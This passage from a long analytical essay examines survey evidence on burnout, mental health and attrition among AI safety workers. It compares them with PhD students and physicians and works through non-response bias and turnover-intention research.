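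The small sample alone makes the estimate imprecise. If 59% of 80 randomly chosen people reported burnout, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 70%. For a subgroup of 40 AI safety workers reporting burnout at the same rate, it would run from about 44% to 74%. Both intervals assume random sampling, which a voluntary survey doesn't provide.

### What a tick next to "burnout" measures

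Greenberg cautioned that burnout "can mean different things to different people", from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The 59% reported some experience of burnout, and each person decided what counted. The figure could therefore include both a researcher who felt flat for a week after a conference deadline and one who hasn't been able to open her laptop for a month.

When a survey asks people to tick a box for burnout, two people in the same condition can give opposite answers because one of them thinks "burnout" is too strong a word. A scored instrument such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory at least gives the same result to people with identical answers, although its cut-off may be debatable.

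Most of Greenberg's respondents are millennials or members of Generation Z, and they may be more willing than older workers to use a psychological label for the same amount of strain. Skeptic Research Center's *Identifying as Mentally Ill Without Symptoms of Mental Illness* reports that people in these generations are more likely than older adults to call mental-health challenges an important part of their identity.

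Rodriguez was surprised that so many people reported challenges, and had even considered leaving, when very few seemed to have major depression or generalized anxiety disorder. She asked Greenberg whether the questionnaires had missed something. He replied that people can struggle a lot without having either disorder. The way clinicians score these disorders supports his answer.

The PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety are common questionnaires that ask how often a person has had certain symptoms over the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 has nine items, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and researchers often use a total of at least 10 as a threshold. *Sociodemographic disparities healthcare system trust and social support mental health*, a study of 9,733 American adults, used that threshold for moderate-to-severe depressive symptoms.

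A researcher who sleeps badly, feels tired, has trouble concentrating and thinks she is a failure, each on more than half the days, scores 2 on each of those four PHQ-9 items, for a total of 8. If she still enjoys things, eats normally and isn't feeling down, she stays under the threshold. In Greenberg's survey, she could tick burnout, impostor syndrome and difficulty switching off, and truthfully say that her work was suffering. The PHQ-9 has no items about loneliness or guilt about taking a weekend off, so neither would add to her score.

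The lack of clinical cases also suggests that most of the 59% who ticked "burnout" had something milder than what the patients in the rehabilitation program described earlier had. Most of the program's fully burned-out patients also scored above the threshold for depression. If the 59% had resembled them, over half of Greenberg's sample would have been depressed. If they had resembled the patients who were only exhausted, about a quarter of the sample would have been. The comparison is loose, because patients in a rehabilitation program are sicker than people at work. The depression answers also seem to reflect mostly milder problems, since 29% ticked hopelessness or depression but few seemed to have the disorder.

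Another explanation is that the people worst affected were missing from the sample. Depressed people may not finish a long optional survey, and some may already have left AI safety work.

### How non-response could change the figures

Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Online screening is an extreme example. Mental Health America's *Lessons from MHA's National Screening and Prevention Program* reports that 78% of the Americans who took its mental-health tests in 2024 scored at risk of a condition. That figure can't be generalized to all Americans, because people usually take such a test when they already suspect that something is wrong.

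The 59% is the right estimate if burned-out people and others were equally likely to answer the survey. If 10% of burned-out people answered but only 5% of others did, the estimate would be too high. For every 100 respondents, the 59 who reported burnout would represent 590 people and the other 41 would represent 820, so the true rate would be 590 out of 1,410, or 42%. If burned-out people were three times as likely to answer, the true rate would be 32%.

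If a share *p* of respondents report a problem, and people with the problem are *r* times as likely to answer the survey as people without the problem, the true share is (*p*/*r*) ÷ (*p*/*r* + 1 − *p*). The table applies this formula to four of Greenberg's results, including the case where people with the problem were half as likely to answer (*r* = 0.5).

| Result | As reported | True share if twice as likely to answer | If three times as likely | If half as likely |
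|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| Burnout | 59% | 42% | 32% | 74% |
| Effectiveness at least moderately hurt | 52% | 35% | 27% | 68% |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 29% | 21% | 62% |

The last column allows for the possibility that the bias could run the other way, since exhausted people ignore optional requests and a survey of current workers excludes anyone who burned out badly enough to quit. Still, the second column seems the most plausible of the three adjustments. The comparison between the 2018 survey and the blog readers suggested that people with a diagnosis were about twice as likely to answer questions about mental health, and the same probably holds for people under strain. If so, about two in five people in these causes would say they had experienced burnout, and more than a quarter would have considered cutting back or leaving.

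A short survey sent to a known list of people would do much to settle the matter. Employers could send it to all their staff, for example, and compare those who answered at once with those who answered only after several reminders. If the late respondents reported much less burnout, the people who never answered would probably report less too.

### How much work the field loses

One AI safety worker asked Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to estimate roughly how much of the field's total output is lost to these problems. The model estimated 6 to 7%, with an 80% confidence interval from about 3% to 13%. The worker skimmed its report and found the conclusion fairly reasonable, but guessed that the true loss was larger. A skim is a weak check, because bad assumptions in such a calculation can look sensible.

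Greenberg's figures allow a simpler test. If only the 52% who reported at least moderate harm lose any output, each would have to lose an average of 12.5%, or five hours of a 40-hour week, for the field as a whole to lose 6.5%, which is believable. But if people whose work suffered were twice as likely as others to answer the survey, they make up 35% of the field, and losing five hours each would reduce the field's output by 4.4%. If they were three times as likely, the loss would be 3.3%. These results fall toward the lower end of the model's interval, though the five hours are an assumption.

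The 303 respondents to the 2018 survey reported working 16,737 hours in two weeks and missing 1,758 because of mental-health problems, which is 9.5% of what they would otherwise have worked. One person reported missing 150 hours, or 75 a week, which is almost a tenth of the total missed. People with a diagnosis missed about 11 hours on average and people without one missed 2, so a sample with too many diagnosed people exaggerates the loss. On the other hand, the count of missed hours excludes days when someone worked but got little done.

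The 2023 answers are harder to interpret. Respondents estimated that they worked nearly 15 fewer productive hours per week than they had planned, but someone who planned 60 hours could fall that far short and still work a full week. Most said they lost up to 10 hours for reasons related to their mental well-being, a range that may include people who lost none. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead has said that earlier groups in its therapy program gained perhaps four to eight productive hours a week. Those participants had sought help, and the claim comes from the program's provider, so it can't show what the average safety worker would gain.

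Even an accurate figure for lost output might overstate what the field could recover. One reader objected to the estimate because stress and motivation share a cause. In this reader's view, people are anxious because they believe the stakes are very high and too few people are working on the problem, but the same belief leads them to change careers and work hard. If the only way to calm them were to weaken the belief, they might also work less. Lost output would then have to be measured against a calmer but less driven workforce, which might produce no more than the present one.

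The objection has some force, because the same people report both effects. Rodriguez recalled an initial high when she became convinced that existential risks were real, and therapists told her this was common. But the objection applies only to strain that comes from the belief itself. Greenberg argues that people can keep their goals but change what motivates them, for example from guilt to excitement or working with others. The nurses who loved their work and could also set it aside suggest that people can do both, although nobody has tested whether an anxious AI safety researcher can learn to. Some of the strain may also have nothing to do with the stakes. A researcher who worries about next month's rent would not lose her sense of purpose if she had a two-year contract.

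Readers of the estimate disagreed about how much of the distress comes from ordinary working conditions. One reader thought that blaming the importance of the work flattered those who do it, and that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers could explain much of the distress, as they do in academia. A second replied that AI safety is comparatively well funded, so similar levels of distress would point to something particular to the field. The first answered that individuals can lack security even in a well-funded field, since many newcomers move between placements of three to five months and have to apply again each time.

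## PhD students and early-career scientists as a baseline

Judging whether ordinary working conditions can explain the distress in AI safety requires knowing how much distress and quitting to expect among young, ambitious researchers in any field. PhD students are probably the best comparison. Many are close in age to newcomers to AI safety and do similar work, and tens of thousands have answered questionnaires about their mental health. Researchers in Sweden have also used medical records to track PhD students over time.

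### What PhD students report

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies of depression covering 23,469 PhD students and nine studies of anxiety covering 15,626. It found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of students and of anxiety in 17%. Most students filled in screening questionnaires, and a score above a cut-off counted as clinically significant.

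The 24% is an average of rates that ranged from 10% to 47% across individual studies, and by the meta-analysis's calculation a new study could plausibly find anything from 4% to 54%. Some of the spread comes from the choice of questionnaire. Studies that used the PHQ-9 with its usual cut-off of 10 gave a pooled rate of 18%, while two American surveys that used a different questionnaire found 38% and 47%.

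Satinsky and colleagues conclude that PhD students are worse off than other young adults, even though screening questionnaires flag about twice as many people as clinical interviews do. Halving the 17% of PhD students who screened positive for anxiety still leaves about double the 4% they cite for generalized anxiety disorder in young American adults. The evidence is weaker for depression, because halving the 24% rate gives 12%, slightly below the 13% to 15% they cite for major depression among young adults. PhD students' depression rate is also similar to the rates they quote for others in demanding training (27% for medical students and 29% for both resident physicians and postdocs). However, *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students*, a systematic review, includes a study in which biomedical PhD students were more depressed and anxious than medical students.

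Levecque, Anseel and colleagues (2017) included their own comparison groups in *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students*. They analyzed survey answers about 12 symptoms from 3,659 PhD students in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. About half had at least two symptoms, and 32% had at least four, which the researchers took to mean a risk of psychiatric disorder. According to Times Higher Education's *Universities urged to tackle PhD mental health crisis*, the students' risk was 2.4 times that of graduates in the general population and 1.9 times that of other students. ECOOM, the group at Ghent University that set up the survey, had invited every junior researcher at the five Flemish universities. This is a better way to recruit than posting a link in a newsletter, but people still chose whether to answer.

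Established academics may be no better off. Levecque and colleagues cite two British studies with the same cut-off, which found that 31.8% of lecturers and senior lecturers and 41.8% of academic employees were at risk. Among the Flemish students, mental health varied with job demands, control over the work, work-family balance, and their supervisor's leadership style. Students reported their working conditions and symptoms at the same time, so bad supervision may have made some of them ill, or illness may have led some to judge their supervisors more harshly.

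The journal *Nature* regularly surveys PhD students around the world, but the respondents are self-selected. Inside Higher Ed reported that 36% of some 6,300 respondents in 2019 had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their PhD. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) presents the newest results, from 3,785 students. Mental health was a main concern for 31%, behind money (42%), pressure to publish (41%) and lack of funding (36%). Half said their university had a long-hours culture. Yet 75% were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, up from 62% in 2022, and the figure ranged from 60% in China to 83% in Brazil. A baseline from these surveys would therefore depend heavily on the year and the country. *Nature* has also surveyed about 7,600 postdocs, of whom 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental-health concerns.

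### Medical records before and during the PhD

A one-time survey can't show whether doing a PhD makes people ill or whether people prone to illness choose PhDs. Two Swedish studies address this with national registers, which record the prescriptions people collect and their hospital stays.

*PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,407 Swedish-born students who started a PhD between 2009 and 2011 and compared them with people who finished a master's degree in the same years but did not go on to a PhD. The study counted a person as depressed in a given year if the registers held a diagnosis of depression or a prescription for antidepressants, and it defined anxiety similarly.

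| Group in Sweden | Depression in a given year | Anxiety in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Master's graduates who did not start a PhD | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Everyone aged 20 to 39 | 7.0% | 6.1% |

Before the PhD, depression rose at the same pace among future PhD students and similar master's graduates. Once the PhD began, it rose faster among the PhD students. Keloharju and colleagues estimated the effect of the PhD by subtracting the change among the master's graduates from the change among the PhD students. The effect averaged 1.1 percentage points and reached 2.4 points in the fifth year, when 9.1% of the PhD students had depression. By this estimate, the PhD accounts for about a quarter of the depression among fifth-year students. The rest would probably have occurred anyway, because depression becomes more common, or at least more often treated, during people's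 twenties and thirties.

*The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) covered 20,085 people who started a PhD between 2006 and 2017. It excluded fields, mainly in medicine, where students spend much of their time on other work. By the fifth year, students were about 40% more likely to collect antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills than in the year before they started, a rise of 2.5 percentage points. Use fell after the fifth year, when many students finish. Hospital stays for mental disorders followed a similar pattern, so it is unlikely that the rise only reflected a greater willingness to see a doctor.

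For comparison, Bergvall and colleagues looked at people whose parent had died suddenly. The bereaved group's use of the same drugs rose by 28% and returned to its earlier level by the second year. The PhD had the larger effect in relative terms, but the death of a parent had a slightly larger effect in percentage points (3 against 2.5), because more of the bereaved group already took medication. The effect of the PhD lasted longer.

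### Why surveys and registers disagree

Sweden's 6.7% is far below the 24% in the meta-analysis, and both methods contribute to the gap. Registers include everyone, so they avoid the bias that arises when unhappy students are more likely to answer a survey. They also require a doctor's judgment, whereas a questionnaire flags many people whom a clinician would not diagnose. But registers miss people who never seek help. Satinsky and colleagues report that only about a quarter of PhD students with mental-health problems said they were receiving treatment. If 240 out of 1,000 students scored above the cut-off and a quarter of them were in treatment, a register would record 60, or 6%, so the two figures could describe the same population.

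Keloharju and colleagues tried to correct for this. In the Swedish population as a whole, 1.2 times as many people are depressed according to a screening questionnaire as according to the registers. Young adults may also be less likely to get treatment, so they multiplied the register figure by both 1.2 and 1.29, because recorded depression is 1.29 times as common among people aged 18 to 70 as among those aged 20 to 39. The result is 10.4%, still less than half of the survey estimate. For anxiety, the same method gives about 12%, much closer to the 17% in the surveys.

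The correction assumes that depressed PhD students seek treatment about as readily as other Swedes. They may not, since students often say they avoid help because they lack time or fear harming their career. If they were half as likely as others to get treatment, the corrected rate would double to about 21% and the gap would almost disappear. Differences between countries also matter, since most studies in the meta-analysis were American, while Swedish PhD students are usually university employees with legal protections, such as the right to change supervisors after a conflict.

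Probably between 10% and 18% of PhD students in general have clinically significant depression at any one time. The lower figure is the corrected Swedish estimate, and the higher one comes from studies using the PHQ-9. The registers are better for measuring change because they follow the same people over time. They show that the PhD does some harm, though much less than one would infer by attributing every student's depression to the program.

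### How many drop out

Levecque et al. and Satinsky et al. both cite older studies in which 30% to 50% of PhD students dropped out, depending on the country and field. At a constant rate over five years, that would mean losing 7% to 13% of the remaining students each year. A similar annual exit rate from AI safety work would not by itself suggest that the field has a special problem.

However, dropping out of a PhD is closer to leaving an organization than to leaving a field. Someone who quits to join a company's research team is still a researcher, and someone who graduates and becomes a management consultant has left research without counting as a dropout. Many students plan to leave academia. In *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 52% said they would most like to work in academia, while 34% said they were less likely to pursue an academic research career than when they started and 37% said they were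 more likely. Of those who preferred another sector, half blamed the funding climate and 45% competition or a lack of jobs.

Mental illness seems to explain only a small part of dropout. Bergvall and colleagues found that students on psychiatric medication were 50% more likely to drop out than the average student. In 2016, 13.5% of active PhD students collected such medication. If that share is typical, bringing their dropout rate down to that of other students would prevent only about 8% of all dropouts. The figure would be lower if some students became ill because their PhD was failing, and higher if it included untreated illness and students who took medication in only some years. Still, most people who leave a PhD probably leave for other reasons, and the same may be true of AI safety.

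### Is AI safety unusually harmful?

The reader who suggested in 2026 that ordinary working conditions could explain much of the distress in AI safety came from outside the field and relied on figures like these. The argument has four steps:

1. AI safety brings together ambitious, intellectually selected young people who compete for status, see the stakes as high and have trouble keeping work within bounds. Early-career academia does the same.
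2. The two groups report similar amounts of distress.
3. In academia, ordinary conditions such as long hours, perfectionism and uncertain careers cause that distress.
4. The same conditions may therefore cause much of the distress in AI safety, so a special burden from thinking about catastrophe may explain less than people in the field suppose.

The reader accepted that the special burden of AI safety work was partly real. People in the field may overrate this burden because the idea flatters them, but it could still explain some of their burnout.

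The claim of similar distress rested on a table that an AI model had compiled. The table compared results from Greenberg's survey of people in high-impact work with figures for academics.

| Greenberg's survey | Figure for academia | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off, 68% | 78% | PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| | 49% | PhD students who said their university had a long-hours culture |
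| Impostor syndrome, 60% | 42% | Frequent impostor thoughts among 302 Australian PhD students |
| Anxiety or worry, 54% | 39% | Symptoms of anxiety disorders among postdocs |
| | 17% | PhD students above a cut-off for anxiety |
| Loneliness or isolation, 32% | 24% | Severe loneliness among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin during the pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression, 29% | 26.5% | Symptoms of depressive disorders among postdocs |
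| | 24% | PhD students above a cut-off for depression |
| Considered cutting back or leaving, 45% | 51% | Postdocs who considered leaving because of work-related mental-health concerns |

The pooled estimates from Satinsky and colleagues, 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety, are correct. The accompanying note gives the source as nine studies of 15,626 students, but that describes only the anxiety estimate. This minor mistake matters less than the difference in measurement. Greenberg's respondents ticked problems on a list, while the students had to reach a cutoff score on a questionnaire. The figures therefore don't show that anxiety is three times as common in AI safety as among PhD students (54% against 17%), or that depression is about equally common in the two groups (29% against 24%).

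Other rows compare different things. A student who leaves at five and doesn't think about work afterward can still say that her university has a long-hours culture. The figure for impostor syndrome also depends on the wording. Only 27% of PhD students in *Nature*'s 2025 survey named it as a main concern, but that is a higher bar than having such thoughts. The last row is the closest match, and the postdocs look worse off there because their 51% excludes anyone who only considered working less.

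A fairer comparison would use clinical depression in both groups. In the PHQ-9 studies, 18% of PhD students scored above the cut-off, and about half of those would probably receive a diagnosis in an interview. At that rate, a sample of 80 people would include about seven with clinical depression. Rodriguez's impression was that very few of Greenberg's respondents had major depression, which gives no reason to think that AI safety is worse than academia. But "very few" could mean two or seven, and both groups were volunteers, so AI safety work could still be modestly worse or modestly better than academia.

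The third step, that ordinary conditions cause academics' distress, has good support for the PhD as a whole, but weaker support for the particular conditions the reader listed. Keloharju and colleagues found no sign that competition makes a PhD more harmful, and found lower rates of depression in programs that were larger, more international, or had students with better school grades. They suggest that competitive programs may have more resources to support students, but they had no data on this. Bergvall and colleagues found that students who worked for a company were 28% less likely to start psychiatric medication than those who worked for a university, perhaps because they worried less about finding a job later. But students on scholarships, who often lacked social insurance, had no higher risk than those with employment contracts. Few of these students faced anything as insecure as a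 three-month placement, so the Swedish results can't show how much harm that does.

Weak boundaries are also hard to classify as an ordinary cause. A researcher may work every weekend because her colleagues do, or because she believes each lost weekend makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. Both would look the same in a survey. If the belief stops her from resting, the stakes are part of the explanation, even though her complaint sounds like any other academic's.

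### Money and short contracts

One reply is that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar distress in both fields points to a burden particular to AI safety. This argument is sound if its premises are true. Suppose academia's low pay, scarce posts and job insecurity add 10 points of distress and AI safety's working conditions add only 5. If total distress were equal, something particular to AI safety would account for the other 5 points. But it is hard to establish that the totals are equal from mismatched surveys, and the original reader also challenged the claim about working conditions. About 2,000 research fellowships are expected in 2026, which shows how common temporary work is in the field.

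Many AI safety fellowships last between nine weeks and five months. About 75% of MATS fellows go on to an extension of six to 12 months, which in 2024 usually required an outside grant. MATS has recently accepted 4% to 7% of applicants. Some alumni of fellowships across the field go on to another fellowship or have spells of unemployment. Postdocs also have insecure jobs, but they usually plan in years rather than months. Pay is the main difference, since some AI safety fellowships pay fairly well.

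This answer works for newcomers, but much less well for researchers with permanent, well-paid jobs at large AI companies. The two sides may therefore be describing different people. Fellows may be anxious mainly because their funding ends soon, and permanent staff mainly because they fear for the future. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people in the field have stable jobs.

A good test would be to compare people with permanent posts to people on short grants. If those with permanent posts had far fewer symptoms, insecurity would look like a major cause. If they were just as distressed, short contracts could not be the main explanation. The Swedish studies suggest that it would be even better to survey fellowship applicants before they learn whether they got in, and again each year. Kidd has said that many people MATS rejects are proficient researchers, so applicants who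 narrowly missed a place would make a reasonable comparison group. Some would find other AI safety work, which the study would have to track.

For now, ordinary causes such as insecure work and long hours are the better default explanation of burnout in AI safety, because they plainly exist there, while the size of any additional burden is unknown. The reader thought this should make people more willing to borrow remedies from academia. A critic replied that academia has known about its mental-health crisis for decades without solving it. The reader agreed but said that academia has at least studied how well its remedies work.

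Among American students in *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 81% of those who spent at least an hour a week with their supervisor were satisfied with their PhD, compared with 72% of those who spent less. The students with more supervision were also more likely to say that the PhD had matched their expectations (65% against 49%). Supervisors may give more time to students who are already doing well, so the extra time may not be the cause. A fellowship could test this cheaply by guaranteeing a weekly hour of supervision to half of its fellows, chosen at random.

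## Thinking about leaving and actually leaving

In the 2026 survey that Greenberg described to 80,000 Hours, 45% of people in high-impact work had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the work's psychological challenges. Many of them will probably stay. Researchers studying other professions have measured how often such thoughts lead to departures, and how much burnout contributes to both the thoughts and the departures.

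Turnover intention is a stated wish or plan to leave, as distinct from actually leaving. *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover* (Tett and Meyer, 1993) defines it more strictly as a conscious and deliberate will to leave the organization. Researchers often ask whether people intend to leave within a set period, such as the next six months.

In an influential model from 1977, William Mobley described how dissatisfaction leads to resignation. A policy researcher who followed his sequence would come to dislike her job, think about quitting, work out what she would lose by quitting, look for other jobs, compare them with her own, decide to leave and then resign. She could stop at any point. *One Hundred Years of Employee Turnover Theory and Research* (Hom, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports that later tests did not support such a fixed order. Some people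 resign on impulse without looking for another job, and some look for offers only to negotiate better pay in their current job.

The 45% figure belongs near the start of Mobley's sequence because it includes people who only wanted a four-day week. The reported result also has no time frame, so someone who briefly considered leaving in 2022 could count the same as someone who has already drafted a resignation letter.

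Small changes in wording can change what a question about leaving measures. For *Workforce guidelines, burnout, work engagement and the intention to leave*, researchers asked Dutch emergency physicians three questions about leaving, but the answers were too inconsistent to combine into one score. Of these physicians, 29% had considered leaving the profession several times or more, and 23% did not expect to be in the same job in ten years. In *Physician and Nurse Well-Being and Preferred Interventions to Address Burnout in Hospital Practice*, 23% of 5,312 American hospital physicians said they would leave their hospital within a year "if possible". That wording measures whether physicians want to leave, so the 23% includes people who know they can't.

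### How well intention predicts departure

Bolt (2022), in *A century of labour turnover research*, reviewed 1,375 studies and found that researchers increasingly use intention as a substitute for actual departures. Intention is the best single predictor they have. Tett and Meyer pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.45 between intention and leaving, compared with −0.33 for commitment to the organization and −0.25 for job satisfaction. (The minus signs mean that committed and satisfied people leave less.)

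These figures are corrected for imprecise questionnaires and for the limits of a yes-or-no outcome. The uncorrected correlations are lower and vary with how researchers measure intention. Scales with several questions about intention had a correlation of 0.39 with leaving, across six samples totaling 1,034 people. The correlation was 0.28 for scales that also covered thoughts of quitting or looking for another job, and 0.24 for single questions about intention. A single question about having considered leaving, like Greenberg's, would probably predict departures no better than a single question about intention.

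*The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link* (Wong and Cheng, 2020), a more recent meta-analysis, covers 216,093 employees in 18 countries. The link between intending to leave and actually leaving varied widely in strength, and was stronger in more individualistic countries. Wong and Cheng explain the gap between intention and departure partly by what people lose when they leave. Saying that one might leave has almost no consequences, so people may think seriously about losing salary or colleagues only when they have to decide.

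To find out how many people leave, researchers have to ask people about their plans and check later who has gone, because correlations don't show this. Hamidi, Bohman and colleagues (2018) did this with 472 physicians at Stanford University in *Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden*. They surveyed the physicians in 2013, and two years later a third party checked the staff directory. Of the 133 physicians who had intended to leave within two years, 33 had left (25%). Of the 333 who had not, 26 had left (8%). Those who intended to leave were about three times as likely to do so, but three-quarters of them were still there.

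*Physicians’ intention to leave direct patient care*, a review, describes two other surveys that followed doctors over time and asked them about leaving patient care altogether.

| Doctors | Intended to leave | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 472 at Stanford, leaving the university | 28% within two years | 13% within two years |
| 1,174 family doctors in England, leaving patient care | 11.8% within five years | 16.5% within five years |
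| 968 specialists in California, leaving patient care | 8.8% within three years | 10.6% within three years |

At Stanford, far more people planned to leave their employer than did, while in England and California slightly more doctors left patient care than had planned to. Fewer doctors may say they intend to give up patient care because it is a bigger step than changing employer, but some who didn't plan to leave still do because of illness or early retirement. Surveys of intentions can therefore overstate how many people will leave an organization and understate how many will leave a field.

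### How well burnout predicts each

Burnout predicts the intention to leave much better than it predicts leaving. At Stanford, 59% of burned-out physicians intended to leave, compared with 18% of the others, a difference of 41 percentage points. Two years later, 21% of the burned-out physicians and 10% of the others had left, a difference of 11 points. When no employment records are available, Hamidi and colleagues suggest estimating burnout's effect on departures by dividing its effect on intention to leave by 3.7.

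Although this effect is smaller, burned-out physicians were still 2.1 times as likely to leave as other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.3). The link remained after Hamidi and colleagues adjusted for working hours, poor sleep, anxiety and depression. Depression predicted intending to leave but not actually leaving. The study's main weakness is its sample, because only about 35% of those invited answered the original survey, and the analysis includes only Stanford-employed faculty who let the researchers keep their email addresses.

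Research on other workers is mixed. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.33 between turnover and the three dimensions of burnout combined. Dyrbye, Major-Elechi and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Nonphysician Health Care Workers’ Burnout and Subsequent Changes in Work Effort*, used payroll and administrative records to link burnout among 26,280 health workers to changes in their work effort over the next 24 months. Such records can show when people reduce their work without resigning.

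Costello, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Burnout in UK care home staff and its effect on staff turnover*, found no link between burnout and turnover. They surveyed 2,062 staff in 97 care home units and compared burnout with the share of staff who left over 12 months. The median unit lost 23% of its staff, but burnout was low, with a median exhaustion score of 14 out of 54. With so few burned-out staff, an effect would have been hard to detect. The study also shows that an employer can lose nearly a quarter of its staff in a year without much burnout.

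### A worked example

Suppose 45 of 100 AI safety workers have considered cutting back or leaving. If all 45 were as likely to leave as the Stanford physicians who intended to, about 11 would leave within two years. About four of the other 55 would also leave if they left at the same rate as the other physicians. The total would be 15 or 16 departures in two years, or about eight a year.

This is probably too many, because having considered leaving is weaker than intending to leave. The table shows how the result changes if only some of the 45 intend to leave and the rest behave like everyone else.

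| How many of the 45 intend to leave | Departures in two years | Departures a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.5 | about 8 |
| Half | 11.6 | about 6 |
| None | 7.8 | about 4 |

The range of four to eight is an illustration, not a measured exit rate, and it applies to leaving an organization. A physician who left Stanford to work at another hospital counted as a departure despite staying in the profession. In England and California, about 3% to 4% of doctors left patient care each year. Some of them were presumably retiring, and few people in AI safety are old enough to retire.

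Other differences could raise the number. Stanford physicians usually have long-term posts, while many newcomers to AI safety must move on when a short placement ends, even if they intended to stay. People may also leave in groups. Hom and colleagues describe research in which people with similar positions in a workplace's communication network often quit in clusters. In a small field, if one popular team leader left, several people could follow and double the year's total. The number is also uncertain because Greenberg's sample was self-selected and included people working on other causes.

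### Wanting to leave and staying

Turnover researchers call people who want to leave but can't "reluctant stayers". They may need the salary or have a partner with a good job nearby, and some have nowhere to go back to.

In an anonymous comment under an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on therapy, the writer describes leaving a job they loved, working with children. They had joined an EA reading group and a fellowship in 2020 and become convinced that more important work needed them. They were then unhappy and unproductive for years, but kept going partly because many EAs they knew were also suffering and still doing the work. When they tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well. The family support they had counted on had also fallen through, and their remaining options offered lower pay for longer hours. They say they would give about a third of their net worth to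 undo the effects of their involvement.

The account is about EA careers in general, and one person's experience can't show how common this is. But it shows why a low exit rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are well. People who were persuaded to give up other careers to join a field may also find it harder to leave, because their skills and contacts in the old career fade.

Some distressed people don't want to leave. The same writer recalls an EA organizer in an AI-related role whose projects were going badly and making the organizer miserable, but who called the suggestion of giving them up "stupid". As far as the writer knew, the organizer was still miserable and unproductive years later. This is hearsay, but it fits what the zookeepers in Bunderson and Thompson's study reported about duty. A survey of turnover intention would record such a person as content to stay.

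Job embeddedness theory holds that people are more likely to stay in a job when they fit it and the surrounding community well, have many ties there, and would have to give up a lot to leave. Hom and colleagues report that these factors predict turnover beyond what job satisfaction and perceived alternatives explain. Someone in AI safety whose housemates and friends all work in the field could lose much of her social life by leaving it, though not by moving to another safety organization. Such ties would therefore reduce departures from the field more than turnover at any one employer.

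Staying can also harm both employees and their organizations. Hom and colleagues cite a study in which being trapped in an unsatisfying job harmed people's mental health, and note that dissatisfied employees may put less into their work instead of resigning. An organization that keeps all its staff could still lose a good deal of their output.

### Leaving without distress

Many people leave jobs they like. In the 1990s Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell introduced the idea of a "shock", an event that makes someone think about leaving. Shocks can be pleasant, such as an unsolicited job offer, or unconnected to the job, such as a partner's move to another city. Sometimes the event triggers a plan the person already had, such as to stop working after having a child.

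Hom and colleagues conclude that shocks cause more departures than dissatisfaction does, but most of the evidence comes from people explaining afterward why they left. They may forget how unhappy they were or prefer to give a flattering reason. Shocks also lead people to leave faster. A safety researcher who is happy in January, receives an offer in March and starts the new job in April would appear content in that year's survey. At Stanford, 26 of the 59 leavers whose intentions were known were not planning to leave when asked two years earlier, although some may have become unhappy after that.

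Irving left AISI for family reasons and to start a nonprofit, without apparent distress. A fellow whose grant runs out may be healthy and devoted to the work but have to leave anyway. Hom and colleagues call people who want to stay but can't "reluctant leavers".

### How much attrition burnout could explain

Of the 61 physicians who left in the Stanford study, 26 had reported burnout. If burned-out physicians had left at the same rate as their colleagues, about 12 of those 26 would still have left. As a rough estimate, burnout could therefore account for about 14 of the 61 departures, or 22%.

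Burnout may be more common in AI safety than the 26% at Stanford, in which case it would explain a larger share of departures. If a share *p* of people are burned out and they are *R* times as likely to leave as others, burnout accounts for *p*(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)) of departures, assuming that it causes the whole difference in leaving rates. With Stanford's *R* of 2.1 and the 59% who reported burnout in Greenberg's survey, the result is 39%. If burned-out people were twice as likely to answer the survey, the burnout rate would be 42% and the result would be 32%.

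Both figures are uncertain. They would be 58% and 49% at the top of the Stanford study's confidence interval, where *R* is 3.3, and 15% and 11% at the bottom. The assumption about cause probably makes them too high, since a bad manager can both exhaust people and drive them away for other reasons. People who tick a box for burnout may also be less ill than the physicians were. If many safety workers leave because their grants end, burnout's share of all departures would be smaller still.

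Burnout therefore seems a poor default explanation for attrition, although it could plausibly contribute to a quarter or a third of departures. Reducing burnout would probably lower the number of people who want to leave by much more than the number who actually leave. An employer that judged a wellbeing program only by its effect on resignations could miss most of the benefit.

A single departure can also have overlapping causes. A tired researcher may accept a recruiter's offer that she would have ignored a year earlier, then truthfully say that she left for a better job. Asking people only once, at the start or at the end, would miss the change. Hom and colleagues describe research in which changes over time in the job satisfaction of individuals and their work groups explained 43% of the variation in turnover, while satisfaction measured at a single point explained 5%.

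## How many people leave

Nobody has published an annual exit rate for AI safety work. The available figures give the share of some group, usually former fellows, who were still in the field when someone checked. The main difficulty in converting that share into a yearly rate is that it requires several assumptions.

### From a share to a yearly rate

If a share *R* of a group remains after *t* years, and the same proportion leaves every year, the annual exit rate is 1 − *R*^(1/*t*). For example, if a group loses 20% of its members over five years, *R* is 0.80, its fifth root is about 0.956, and the exit rate is about 4.4% a year. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is a little low because each year's leavers come out of a smaller group. The gap is wider for heavier losses. A group that loses 60% of its members in five years has an annual exit rate of about 17%, while dividing by five gives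 12%.

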